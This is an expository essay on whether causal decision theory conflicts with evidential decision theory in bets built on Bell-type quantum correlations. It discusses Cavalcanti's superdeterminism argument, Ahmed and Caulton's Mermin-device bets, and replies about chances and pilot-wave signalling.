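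Superdeterminism and backward causation can be hard to tell apart even in theory, because in both the hidden variables are correlated with the buttons. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) points out that this correlation alone does not make a theory superdeterministic, and uses causal graphs to distinguish the two. If the arrow runs from the buttons back to the particles, CDT's expected score is 2.828. If arrows run from an earlier cause to both the buttons and the particles, the expected score is at most 2, although the observed statistics are the same.

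Cavalcanti is less certain about acausal correlation. Its proponents presumably think that an act's effects travel no faster than light, since otherwise they would have no reason to call the correlations acausal. Cavalcanti infers that Alice's causal probabilities must take the local form. Koberinski and colleagues think it unfair to impose that form on CDT. Schwarz, discussing a similar bet in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, argues that CDT should use the chances that quantum physics supplies. If they are right, acausal correlation also gives 2.828, and only superdeterminism remains a problem.

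The list is incomplete. DeBrota and List divide Bell's assumptions into seven theses, and a theory could reject any one of them while keeping the other six. One is that facts hold absolutely, not only relative to an observer. Cavalcanti's argument, though, depends only on whether a hypothesis lets CDT use the quantum probabilities.

### Why measurements do not separate the hypotheses

Each of the four hypotheses is meant to explain the same quantum predictions. If Alice thinks they predict exactly the same observations, she could play the game for years and see a score of 2.828 every time without becoming any less confident in superdeterminism.

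Randomising the buttons does not rule out a common cause, because a superdeterminist can say that it also controls the coin or the random-number generator. Experimenters have used light from distant galaxies to choose the settings. A common cause would then have to lie very far in the past, which makes superdeterminism harder to believe but does not change the results it predicts. *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) calls superdeterminism "a loophole that always persists".

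Alice cannot look at the hidden variables either. In other Newcomb-style problems, somebody could usually inspect the relevant fact, such as what is in the opaque box, even if the player is not allowed to. Cavalcanti argues that an agent who knew the hidden variables could use them to send signals faster than light, so they must be hidden from everyone. The check is therefore impossible in principle if the hypotheses agree exactly with quantum mechanics. Some superdeterministic models predict small departures from quantum mechanics, and physicists have proposed tests of these models, but Waegell and McQueen do not find the tests compelling.

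Alice's credence in superdeterminism must therefore rest on other grounds. The usual objection to superdeterminism is that it requires a conspiracy. Shimony, Horne and Clauser argued in 1976 that if a hidden factor could always be controlling experimenters' random choices, we could learn nothing from any experiment. A randomised trial of smoking, for example, would be worthless if a common cause made the coin assign the people with the cancer gene to smoke. A superdeterminist can reply that the common cause operates only in experiments on entangled particles. Waegell and McQueen accept that this is consistent, since the same coin tosses could give fair samples in a drug trial and unfair ones in a test of Bell's inequality. But they think superdeterminists should explain the exception, and they call the programme "pre-scientific".

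In superdeterminism's favor, Cavalcanti points out that it is the only one of the four that fully respects the ordinary forward causal order of relativity, the best available theory of causal structure. These considerations support a low credence in superdeterminism, but not zero.

### A bound for small credences

Let e be Alice's total credence in the hypotheses that limit F to 2. Cavalcanti averages over all the hypotheses, as CDT requires, which gives

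expected F ≤ 2e + 2.828 × (1 − e)

Alice's expected F is below 2.828 whenever e is above zero, so Cavalcanti concludes that Bob can always choose a winning score between the two. Someone who plays will then almost certainly win, but a follower of CDT will decline because her expected F is below the winning score. If the winning score is 2.8, she will decline when e is above about 3.4%. If e were only 1%, Bob could raise the winning score to 2.825 and use about six million pairs of boxes, fewer than the number of photon pairs Poh and colleagues recorded.

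The bound is correct, but it does not follow that Alice should decline. She wins if the actual score is above 2.8, and her average expectation can be below 2.8 even if she is very likely to win. Suppose a woman has an appointment at 10:00. She has a 90% chance of catching a train that arrives at 9:50 and a 10% chance of having to take one that arrives at 12:00. Her average arrival time is 10:03, but she will probably be on time.

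Alice's position is similar. If one of the hypotheses without the limit is true, the score will be about 2.828 and she will almost certainly win. If one of the others is true, her causal probabilities imply that the score will be 2 or less and that she will almost certainly lose. Her causal probability of winning is therefore about 1 − e, and playing is worth about $1,000,000 × (1 − e).

| Credence e | Highest expected F | Causal probability of winning | Causal value of playing |
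|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.820 | 99% | $990,000 |
| 10% | 2.746 | 90% | $900,000 |
| 50% | 2.414 | 50% | $500,000 |
| 99% | 2.008 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 99.95% | 2.000 | 0.05% | $500 |

Since the alternative is $1,000, CDT recommends playing unless e is above 99.9%. An agent who is 99% sure of superdeterminism should still play. With Bob's payoffs, as in Newcomb's problem, a credence of one in a thousand in the favourable hypotheses is enough to make CDT agree with EDT.

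The four hypotheses are about how nature works in general, so whichever is true applies to every box in the row. Cavalcanti's step from the average to the choice would be valid if e were instead the proportion of boxes with fixed marks. The actual score would then be a mixture of 2 and 2.828, and it would fall below 2.8 if more than 3.4% of the boxes had fixed marks.

### Payoffs that restore the conflict

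Bob can restore the conflict by making the prize proportional to the score. Suppose he sells a contract that pays $1,000 × F, for a price of $2,820. Everyone expects it to pay about $2,828, so EDT recommends buying it for a gain of about $8. Under CDT, the contract is worth at most

$2,000 × e + $2,828 × (1 − e) = $2,828 − $828 × e

so Alice should refuse it if e is above about 1%. For any e above zero, Bob can find a price that is low enough for EDT and too high for CDT. With this contract, the expected score is what matters, and Cavalcanti's bound does the work it was meant to do.

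However, the amount at stake shrinks along with e. On a contract of this size, a follower of CDT can miss a gain of at most $828 × e. If her credence in superdeterminism is one in a million, that is less than a tenth of a cent. Bob would also have to know the quantum score of his apparatus very accurately. Poh and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.00051, which is as large as the effect of an e of about 0.06%. At lower credences, the disagreement would be smaller than the uncertainty in their measurement.

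Bob can also keep the prize at $1,000,000 and raise the sum Alice gets for declining. If he offers her $999,000 to stay out, EDT still recommends playing, because with 200,000 pairs she is almost certain to win. CDT recommends declining if e is above 0.1%. To exploit a smaller e, he would have to offer more. The same conflict arises if she must risk $999,000 of her own money for the chance to gain $1,000. Bob can make the two theories disagree at any e above zero if he sets steep enough odds and uses enough boxes to make bad luck less likely than e.

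With either set of payoffs, two followers of CDT who agree about every possible observation may bet differently because they disagree about causes. If Alice would pay at most $2,787 for the contract and expected a score of exactly 2 under the limiting hypotheses, we could infer that her e was about 5%. Cavalcanti finds this result surprising. He thinks a defender of CDT could accept it and say, as Lewis said about Newcomb's problem, that the game rewards irrational players, but that if the result is not accepted, CDT is wrong.

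### Whether Alice may ignore superdeterminism

A defender of CDT might say that Alice should leave such a remote hypothesis out of her calculation, just as tea drinkers ignore the possibility that their tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti replies that people ignore remote hypotheses to save effort, because they judge in advance that including them would not change the decision. A participant in an online forum doubted that people do this, and thought the process Cavalcanti describes would be hopelessly impractical to compute.

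The reply does fit Bob's original game, where Alice can ignore superdeterminism because no moderate credence in it would change her decision. That reason doesn't apply to the contract, because Bob sets the price so that even a small e changes her decision. She could still ignore superdeterminism on the grounds that little money is at stake.

A defender of CDT also cannot dismiss superdeterminism with the disputed symmetry argument that Cavalcanti uses for tea. To cancel superdeterminism's effect on the expected score, an opposite hypothesis would have to imply a causal score above 2.828 and a hidden correlation that always lowers the observed score to 2.828. Such a hypothesis is logically possible, but it lacks the support that relativity gives superdeterminism.

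Cavalcanti also replies that the tea hypothesis changes what people should expect to see. If tea destroyed universes, nobody would be around to have a second cup, so every cup that anyone has finished is evidence that tea is safe. The causal hypotheses about entangled particles make no difference to what anyone should expect to see, so a follower of CDT who starts with some credence in superdeterminism will never get evidence that allows her to discard it.

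### Whose act is Charlie's button?

Ahmed and Caulton object to a different part of the argument. Cavalcanti's formula makes the credences in the hypotheses K independent of both buttons, as though Alice were choosing both, but Charlie chooses his own. From Alice's point of view, his choice is part of the state of the world, and CDT allows her to treat it as evidence about other things she does not influence. If superdeterminism is true, his button is evidence about the marks in the boxes. Ahmed and Caulton conclude that Cavalcanti's argument is invalid.

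How much this matters depends on how the common cause works. Suppose every pair of boxes has exactly one colour combination that gives the wrong product. Random pressing would select that combination 25% of the time, but the common cause reduces the rate to 14.6%, which produces the quantum score.

If the common cause works only through Charlie's buttons, perhaps by controlling his random-number generator, then Alice's choices are unrelated to the marks. She can use the whole correlation, so her causal expectation of F is 2.828 and CDT agrees with EDT. If it works only through Alice's buttons, she learns nothing from Charlie's choices, and Cavalcanti's limit of 2 is correct.

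If it works equally through both, the answer lies in between. When Charlie presses red, the probability that the wrong combination includes his red marble is 43%, instead of 50%. CDT does not let Alice treat her own button as evidence, so her probability of hitting the wrong combination is half that, 21.5%. Her causal expectation of F is then 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.215), or about 2.28.

In this last case, Alice would still expect to lose Bob's game if she were certain of superdeterminism, and she would still undervalue the contract, though by less than Cavalcanti calculates. The objection therefore defeats the general proof, but a conflict remains in any version where the common cause works partly through Alice. Bob could avoid the objection by letting one player choose the buttons at both ends, and Ahmed and Caulton's bets already have a single agent choose both settings.

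## Ahmed and Caulton's bets on matching readings

Cavalcanti suspected that CDT would give the same advice to an agent who thinks nothing fixes the results in advance. Ahmed and Caulton agree but think he gave no good argument for it, and they designed a new family of bets to supply one.

### Two receivers with three settings

The physicist David Mermin described the device in 1981. A source sends one particle to receiver A and another to receiver B. Each receiver has a switch with settings 1, 2 and 3, and shows "yes" or "no" after each run. The results follow a simple pattern:

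- If both receivers are on the same setting, their readings always match.
- If they are on different settings, their readings match in 25% of runs.
- Each receiver, considered alone, shows "yes" half the time on every setting.

Physicists can build the device using pairs of entangled particles. As Schwarz explains, each switch turns a magnet, and the receiver shows whether the particle's spin, a quantum property, points along the magnetic field or against it. When the magnets are parallel, the two spins are always opposite, so B labels its results the opposite way to make the readings match. The three magnet orientations are 120° apart, so quantum mechanics predicts that readings at different settings match with probability cos² 60°, or 25%.

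The perfect matches suggest that both particles leave the source with the same three answers, one for each setting. The table shows four of the eight possible sets of answers. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives the other four and leaves the matches unchanged.

| Answers for settings 1, 2, 3 | Settings 1 and 2 | Settings 1 and 3 | Settings 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Match | Match | Match |
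| Yes, yes, no | Match | Differ | Differ |
| Yes, no, yes | Differ | Match | Differ |
| No, yes, yes | Differ | Differ | Match |

There are three settings and only two possible answers, so at least two settings must share an answer. Every row therefore contains at least one match. If m₁₂ is the proportion of particle pairs that would match on settings 1 and 2, and so on, then

m₁₂ + m₁₃ + m₂₃ ≥ 1

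The observed match rates add up to only 0.75. Like the limit of 2 in the marble game, this inequality assumes that the answers are independent of the settings. If the particles do carry answers, those answers must tend to differ on whichever settings the agent will choose.

### Three hypotheses without causal links

Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses about the experiment and argue that under three of them, CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics. In all three, the correlations hold but the agent's settings have no influence at a distance or on the past.

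| Hypothesis | What it says |
|---|---|
| Fixed readings | The particles carry answers from the source. The answers are correlated with the settings the agent will choose, but the settings do not influence them. |
| Linked readings | The readings are correlated with each other even given the settings and the state of the particles, and no causal connection explains this. |
| Remote setting | The chance of a reading on one receiver depends on the setting of the other, and no causal connection explains this. |

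The fixed-readings hypothesis covers both superdeterminism and the possibility that the particles' state causes the agent's choice. As in the marble game, CDT could use the quantum probabilities if the settings had a real influence, either at a distance or on the past. Ahmed and Caulton concede that the conflict never arises on the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of the world.

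Tim Maudlin has argued that a correlation predicted by a theory cannot be accidental according to that theory, and so must indicate a causal connection. Ahmed and Caulton reply that a theory can predict a correlation without explaining it causally. Defining "cause" so that every lawlike connection counts as causal would only rename the connection. They also see nothing unusual in asking what an agent should do given a particular hypothesis, since Newcomb's problem stipulates that there is no backward causation.

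### The bet on different settings

The agent chooses one of six packages, each made up of two different settings and a bet that the readings will match or that they will differ. A winning bet pays $2 on a match and $1 on a mismatch. The agent pays nothing to play.

The match rate is 25% whichever pair of settings the agent chooses. Under EDT, a bet on a match is worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and a bet on a mismatch is worth 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so EDT recommends betting on a mismatch.

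Now suppose the agent follows CDT and is sure that the fixed-readings hypothesis is true. Her settings do not influence the answers, so she uses the same credences about them to evaluate all six packages. Her causal probabilities of a match on the three pairs therefore add up to at least 1. Suppose m₁₂ is the highest of the three and m₂₃ the lowest. Then

1 − m₂₃ ≤ m₁₂ + m₁₃ ≤ 2 × m₁₂

The left side is the value of the best bet on a mismatch, and the right side is the value of betting on a match with settings 1 and 2. So CDT values at least one bet on a match as highly as any bet on a mismatch.

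If she thinks that the particles always match on exactly one pair of settings, and considers each pair equally likely, each causal probability is 1/3. All six packages are then worth about $0.67, and CDT allows her to choose any of them. In his 2014 book, Ahmed challenged defenders of CDT who accept his assumptions about causes to play against him, expecting to win a dollar every four runs on average. A follower of CDT with these credences could avoid losing by always betting on a mismatch. CDT allows this, but would not if the prize for a match were larger.

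| Prize for a match | EDT value: match | EDT value: mismatch | CDT value: match | CDT value: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| $2.40 | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.80 | $0.67 |
| $2.90 | $0.73 | $0.75 | $0.97 | $0.67 |
| $3.10 | $0.78 | $0.75 | $1.03 | $0.67 |

At any prize between $2 and $3, CDT requires a bet on a match and EDT recommends a bet on a mismatch. With a prize of $2.40, an agent who follows CDT wins an average of $0.60 per run, but could have averaged $0.75 by betting on a mismatch.

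More deliberation does not help her. Suppose she becomes confident that she will choose settings 1 and 2. This is evidence that the answers for those settings differ, so her credence in a match there falls to 25%, and her credence in a match on each of the other pairs rises to 37.5%. A bet on a match with settings 1 and 3, which has a prize of $2.40, is then worth $0.90, while a bet on a mismatch with settings 1 and 2 is worth $0.75. She therefore still prefers to bet on a match, but with a pair of settings she does not expect to choose. Once she expects to choose settings 1 and 3, she has the same reason to switch again, like the traveller trying to avoid Death.

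The timing of the bet matters more. In Schwarz's description, the agent first chooses the settings and then the bet. If these are separate decisions, the settings are already fixed when she bets, and CDT allows her to use them as evidence. Her credence in a match is then 25%, so she bets on a mismatch, as EDT recommends. CDT and EDT conflict only if she has to choose the settings and the bet together. Ahmed and Caulton suggest letting the agent choose her bet after the run but before she sees the readings. This would guarantee that the bet does not influence the readings, and would also allow her to use the settings as evidence.

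### The bet on equal settings

In the other bet, the agent can either decline or pay $z to set both receivers to the same setting and win $1 if the readings match. Under EDT, the bet is worth 1 − z, because equal settings always produce a match, so the agent should take it at any price below $1. Under CDT, it is worth x − z, where x is the causal probability of a match.

If the particles carry identical answers, x is 1 and the theories agree. This bet is aimed at agents who accept one of the other two hypotheses. Ahmed and Caulton argue that, if neither receiver influences the other, CDT must treat the chance of each reading as independent of the other reading. Let p be the chance of "yes" on A and q the chance of "yes" on B, with both on setting 1. The chance of a match is then

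p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If p and q are both 0.5, the chance of a match is also 0.5. At a price of 90 cents, an agent who follows CDT expects to lose 40 cents on average, so she declines a bet that would always win her 10 cents.

She might answer that her x is 1 because the record makes her certain of a match. The formula equals 1 only if p and q are both 1 or both 0, so each receiver must have a definite answer for each setting. If the remote setting also makes no difference, the answers form one of the patterns in the table, and her causal probabilities of a match on different settings add up to at least 1. This answer therefore removes the conflict over equal settings but leaves her with the one over different settings.

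Ahmed and Caulton conclude that any non-zero credence in one of the three hypotheses is a strong reason to reject CDT. Let e be the agent's total credence in the three. Suppose these hypotheses give a causal probability of 0.5 for a match on equal settings, and her other hypotheses give 1. Then x is 1 − 0.5e. If e is 1%, x is 0.995, so at a price of 99.7 cents EDT recommends taking the bet and CDT recommends declining it.

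If she is certain of a match on equal settings, the bet on different settings can be adjusted instead. Her causal probability of a match is at least 1/4 + e/12 on some pair of different settings, and CDT requires a bet on a match when the prize is above

(9 − e) / (3 + e) dollars

This is about $2.43 when e is 50%, $2.87 when it is 10% and $2.99 when it is 1%. EDT recommends a mismatch for prizes up to $3, so the theories disagree about some prizes whenever e is above zero. In this range, following CDT loses at most e/(3 + e) dollars per run on average, or about a third of a cent when e is 1%. As with Cavalcanti's contract, a small credence leads only to small losses unless the stakes are very large.

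### Which chances CDT should use

Koberinski and colleagues deny that CDT requires the readings to be independent. They defend Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, in which the agent weights each outcome by her credence in the conditional "if I did this, that would happen". This credence should equal what she takes to be the chance of the outcome given the act. According to both quantum theory and the experimental record, the chance of a match is 25% when the settings differ and 100% when they are the same. CDT therefore recommends betting on a mismatch in the first case and accepting the bet in the second, as EDT does.

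On this view, "causes" in CDT stands for physical dependencies. Causal connections are the most familiar dependencies, but Koberinski and colleagues think quantum mechanics has revealed others. They believe Ahmed takes the word "causal" too seriously, and they point out that Gibbard and Harper did not use the name "causal decision theory", which Lewis introduced later.

Koberinski and colleagues also find a contradiction in the argument against CDT. Under the linked-readings hypothesis, outcome independence is false, because one reading carries information about the other even given the settings and the state of the particles. But Ahmed and Caulton calculate what CDT recommends by multiplying the chances of the two readings, which is correct only if outcome independence holds. They also assume that each reading is independent of the remote setting, which is false under the remote-setting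 hypothesis. Koberinski and colleagues add that anyone who accepted these assumptions about chances, including a follower of EDT, would have to bet against the evidence.

Their reply to the fixed-readings hypothesis is weaker. They call the hypothesis a "noncontextual" theory, one in which each measurement reveals a value that does not depend on what else anyone measures, and cite a theorem by Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker that rules out such theories. But the device needs answers for only three settings, and the table shows that particles can carry them. The observed match rates rule out these answers only if they are independent of the settings, and under the fixed-readings hypothesis they are not.

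The idea that CDT may use every lawlike dependence also needs some restriction. A predictor's success might be lawlike, as might the correlation between a gene and smoking. If CDT could use those correlations, it would recommend taking one box and giving up smoking, and would no longer differ from EDT. Cavalcanti insists that CDT's defenders need a single account of what an act can influence and must apply it to every decision problem.

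Koberinski and colleagues suggest such an account when they say that conditioning on common causes does not remove quantum correlations. In Fred's case, conditioning on the gene does remove the correlation between smoking and cancer, so CDT ignores that correlation. If one of the other two hypotheses is true, no fact about the particles' past accounts for the matches in this way, so CDT may use them. The restriction is reasonable, but it does not help an agent who believes in superdeterminism. She believes that an earlier event accounts for the correlation between the settings and the answers, just as the gene does for smoking and cancer.

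A more radical response changes what CDT holds fixed. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) observes that CDT usually treats everything outside a decision's future light cone, where no signal from the decision could reach, as independent of the decision. The paper keeps CDT's focus on what would happen if the agent acted differently, but allows that the past and distant places might then be different too. An agent who reasoned this way could use the quantum statistics on all three hypotheses, but she would also have to explain why she did not take one box in Newcomb's problem.

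Schwarz discusses the argument as it appears in Ahmed's book and asks why CDT should use any chances other than those of quantum physics. He takes Ahmed to answer that the chances in CDT should measure how far an act influences an outcome. Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance does this. Suppose somebody has run the device with both switches on 3 and, before showing the agent the readings, offers her a bet on a match for 90 cents. Buying the bet does not influence the readings. If that made the chance of a match one half whether or not she bought it, the chance would be one half overall, even though the readings already match.

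A defender of CDT could instead ask what the chance of a match would be if the agent took each option. In this example, the chance would be 1 whether or not she bought the bet. For the bet on different settings, Schwarz considers theories on which the particles have no definite spins until a measurement "collapses" their joint state. If the agent set the switches to 1 and 2, the collapse would produce matching readings with a chance of one quarter, so she should bet on a mismatch. This argument is convincing for such theories, but a superdeterminist does not believe in the collapse and thinks the chance of one quarter reflects how often particles with certain answers happen to arrive when the switches are on 1 and 2.

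### Chances that vary from run to run

Ahmed and Caulton anticipate the objection that their assumptions contradict quantum mechanics. They admit that the assumptions imply a Bell inequality for the chances used in CDT. But they think those chances should describe what an act tends to bring about on one occasion, and such single-case chances could vary between runs without matching the long-run frequencies. They compare this with Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is correlated with a full box over many games, but in any one game the contents are independent of the choice, given the causal facts of that game.

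Koberinski and colleagues reply that Bell's theorem already allows the chances to vary from run to run. In the most extreme case, every run has a definite answer for every setting, so the chances are all 0 or 1 and change whenever the answers change. The match chances in each run still add up to at least 1, and so do their averages over all the runs. If the agent's choices of settings are independent of this variation, the runs for each pair of settings are a fair sample of all the runs. The observed match rates should then add up to about 1 or more, but they add up to 0.75.

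The only remaining way to keep the single-case chances is to let them vary with the settings, so that when the agent chooses 1 and 2, the readings at those settings tend not to match. Newcomb's problem works the same way. But anyone who accepts this correlation comes very close to accepting the fixed-readings hypothesis. The comparison with Newcomb's problem therefore supports the claim of a conflict for believers in superdeterminism, but gives believers in the other two hypotheses no reason to abandon the quantum chances.

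### Influence without signalling

The de Broglie–Bohm theory, also called pilot-wave theory, raises a different question, because in it the agent influences the remote reading but cannot control it. A wave guides each particle. Whether the particle moves up or down in its magnet depends on where it started and, if it is entangled, on how the distant magnet is turned. Turning the switch on B can therefore change the reading on A.

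Someone watching A would not notice the switch on B being turned, because the changes to A's readings balance (Valentini 2024, *De Broglie-Bohm Quantum Mechanics*). Suppose A would show "yes" in 500 of 1,000 runs, and turning the switch would change 150 of these readings to "no". It would also change 150 other readings from "no" to "yes", so A would still show "yes" 500 times. This balance holds if the particles' starting positions follow the Born rule, the usual quantum formula for the probability of finding a particle in a given place. Physicists who work on the theory call this condition quantum equilibrium.

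An agent who knew exactly where the particles started could predict which readings would change and use this to send a message faster than light. According to the usual account, nobody in equilibrium can know the positions more precisely than the Born rule allows. The agent therefore has to average over the particles' possible starting positions, and Koberinski and colleagues say this averaging removes any causal connection from her credences.

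That is true of her credences about a single reading. If "yes" on A pays $1, the bet is worth 50 cents wherever she sets the switch on B. But she can change the value of a bet on a match. If A is on setting 1, she can raise the chance of a match from 25% to 100% by turning B from setting 2 to setting 1. Part of the change comes from the switch's ordinary effect on B's own reading. But if the particles' state is independent of the settings, Bell's theorem implies that local effects cannot explain the match rates for all the settings together. She still cannot use the matches to send a message, because nobody can see them until someone compares the two records.

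CDT should count this dependence even if the agent does not know which way an act will change the outcome in a particular case. Throwing a die slightly harder may change which number comes up, but it does not make a six more likely. CDT includes that influence in its average, but the influence does not change the value of a bet on a six. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, averaging over the starting positions gives the quantum match rates, so CDT values a bet on a mismatch at $0.75 and a bet on a match at $0.50.

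A defender of CDT might want to count only influences that can carry a signal, perhaps because relativity seems to allow no others. But Ahmed and Caulton mention the view that relativity forbids only faster-than-light signalling, which would leave room for faster-than-light influences that cannot carry a signal. They also cite Bell's complaint that the notion of signalling is too vague for a fundamental principle. "Who do we think we are?", Bell wrote, asking whether only physicists can signal, or chemists and pocket calculators too. The same complaint applies to a decision theory that makes signalling the test of influence. Under such a rule, an agent who accepted the de Broglie–Bohm theory would have to ignore an influence that she has according to that theory, and could end up betting on a match.

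The influence would become testable if some particles were out of equilibrium. Turning the switch on B might then change 200 readings on A from "yes" to "no" and only 100 from "no" to "yes". The number of "yes" readings would fall by 100, so someone watching A could work out that the switch on B had moved. *Signal-Locality and Subquantum Information in Deterministic Hidden-Variables Theories* states the general result that such signals are possible in pilot-wave theory if and only if the particles are out of equilibrium. *The trouble with pilot-wave theory* (2024) concludes that our inability to send them is a peculiarity of equilibrium and not a law of physics.

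Valentini compares the Born rule to an equilibrium that a system settles into over time. In one computer simulation, particles that started far from the Born distribution approached it roughly exponentially. Ordinary matter has had billions of years of violent history to do the same, so laboratory particles should be very close to equilibrium. But some particles left over from the early universe may not have settled completely. *Hidden Variables and the Large-Scale Structure of Spacetime* describes how physicists might identify such particles by measuring random samples from a population of relics and looking for departures from quantum statistics. They could then use the rest of the population to send signals.

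An agent with only ordinary matter cannot set up the test herself. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) argues that no preparation or measurement can take matter out of equilibrium. She would have to find matter that is already out of equilibrium, and perhaps none exists. Other physicists assume that the Born rule held at the beginning of the universe, which would leave no such matter to find. Valentini calls their reasoning circular because they assume the rule at the start to derive it later. He thinks that only observation can show whether the universe began in equilibrium.

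*Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) disputes the claim that equilibrium makes signalling impossible. It argues that the usual proofs assume that every measurement result depends only on particle positions, and that the wave contains all the information anyone could have about those positions. Without these assumptions, an agent might be able to learn the positions more precisely than the Born rule allows, and so send signals even in equilibrium. No experiment has yet shown such a signal.

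If one did, it would count strongly against the three acausal hypotheses as Ahmed and Caulton state them, since all three are supposed to reproduce the ordinary quantum statistics. A superdeterminist could still say that an earlier event had fixed both the switch on B and the readings on A. But if the sender spelled out a message by turning the switch, the superdeterminist would have to explain how the particles came to carry that message before she had thought of it.
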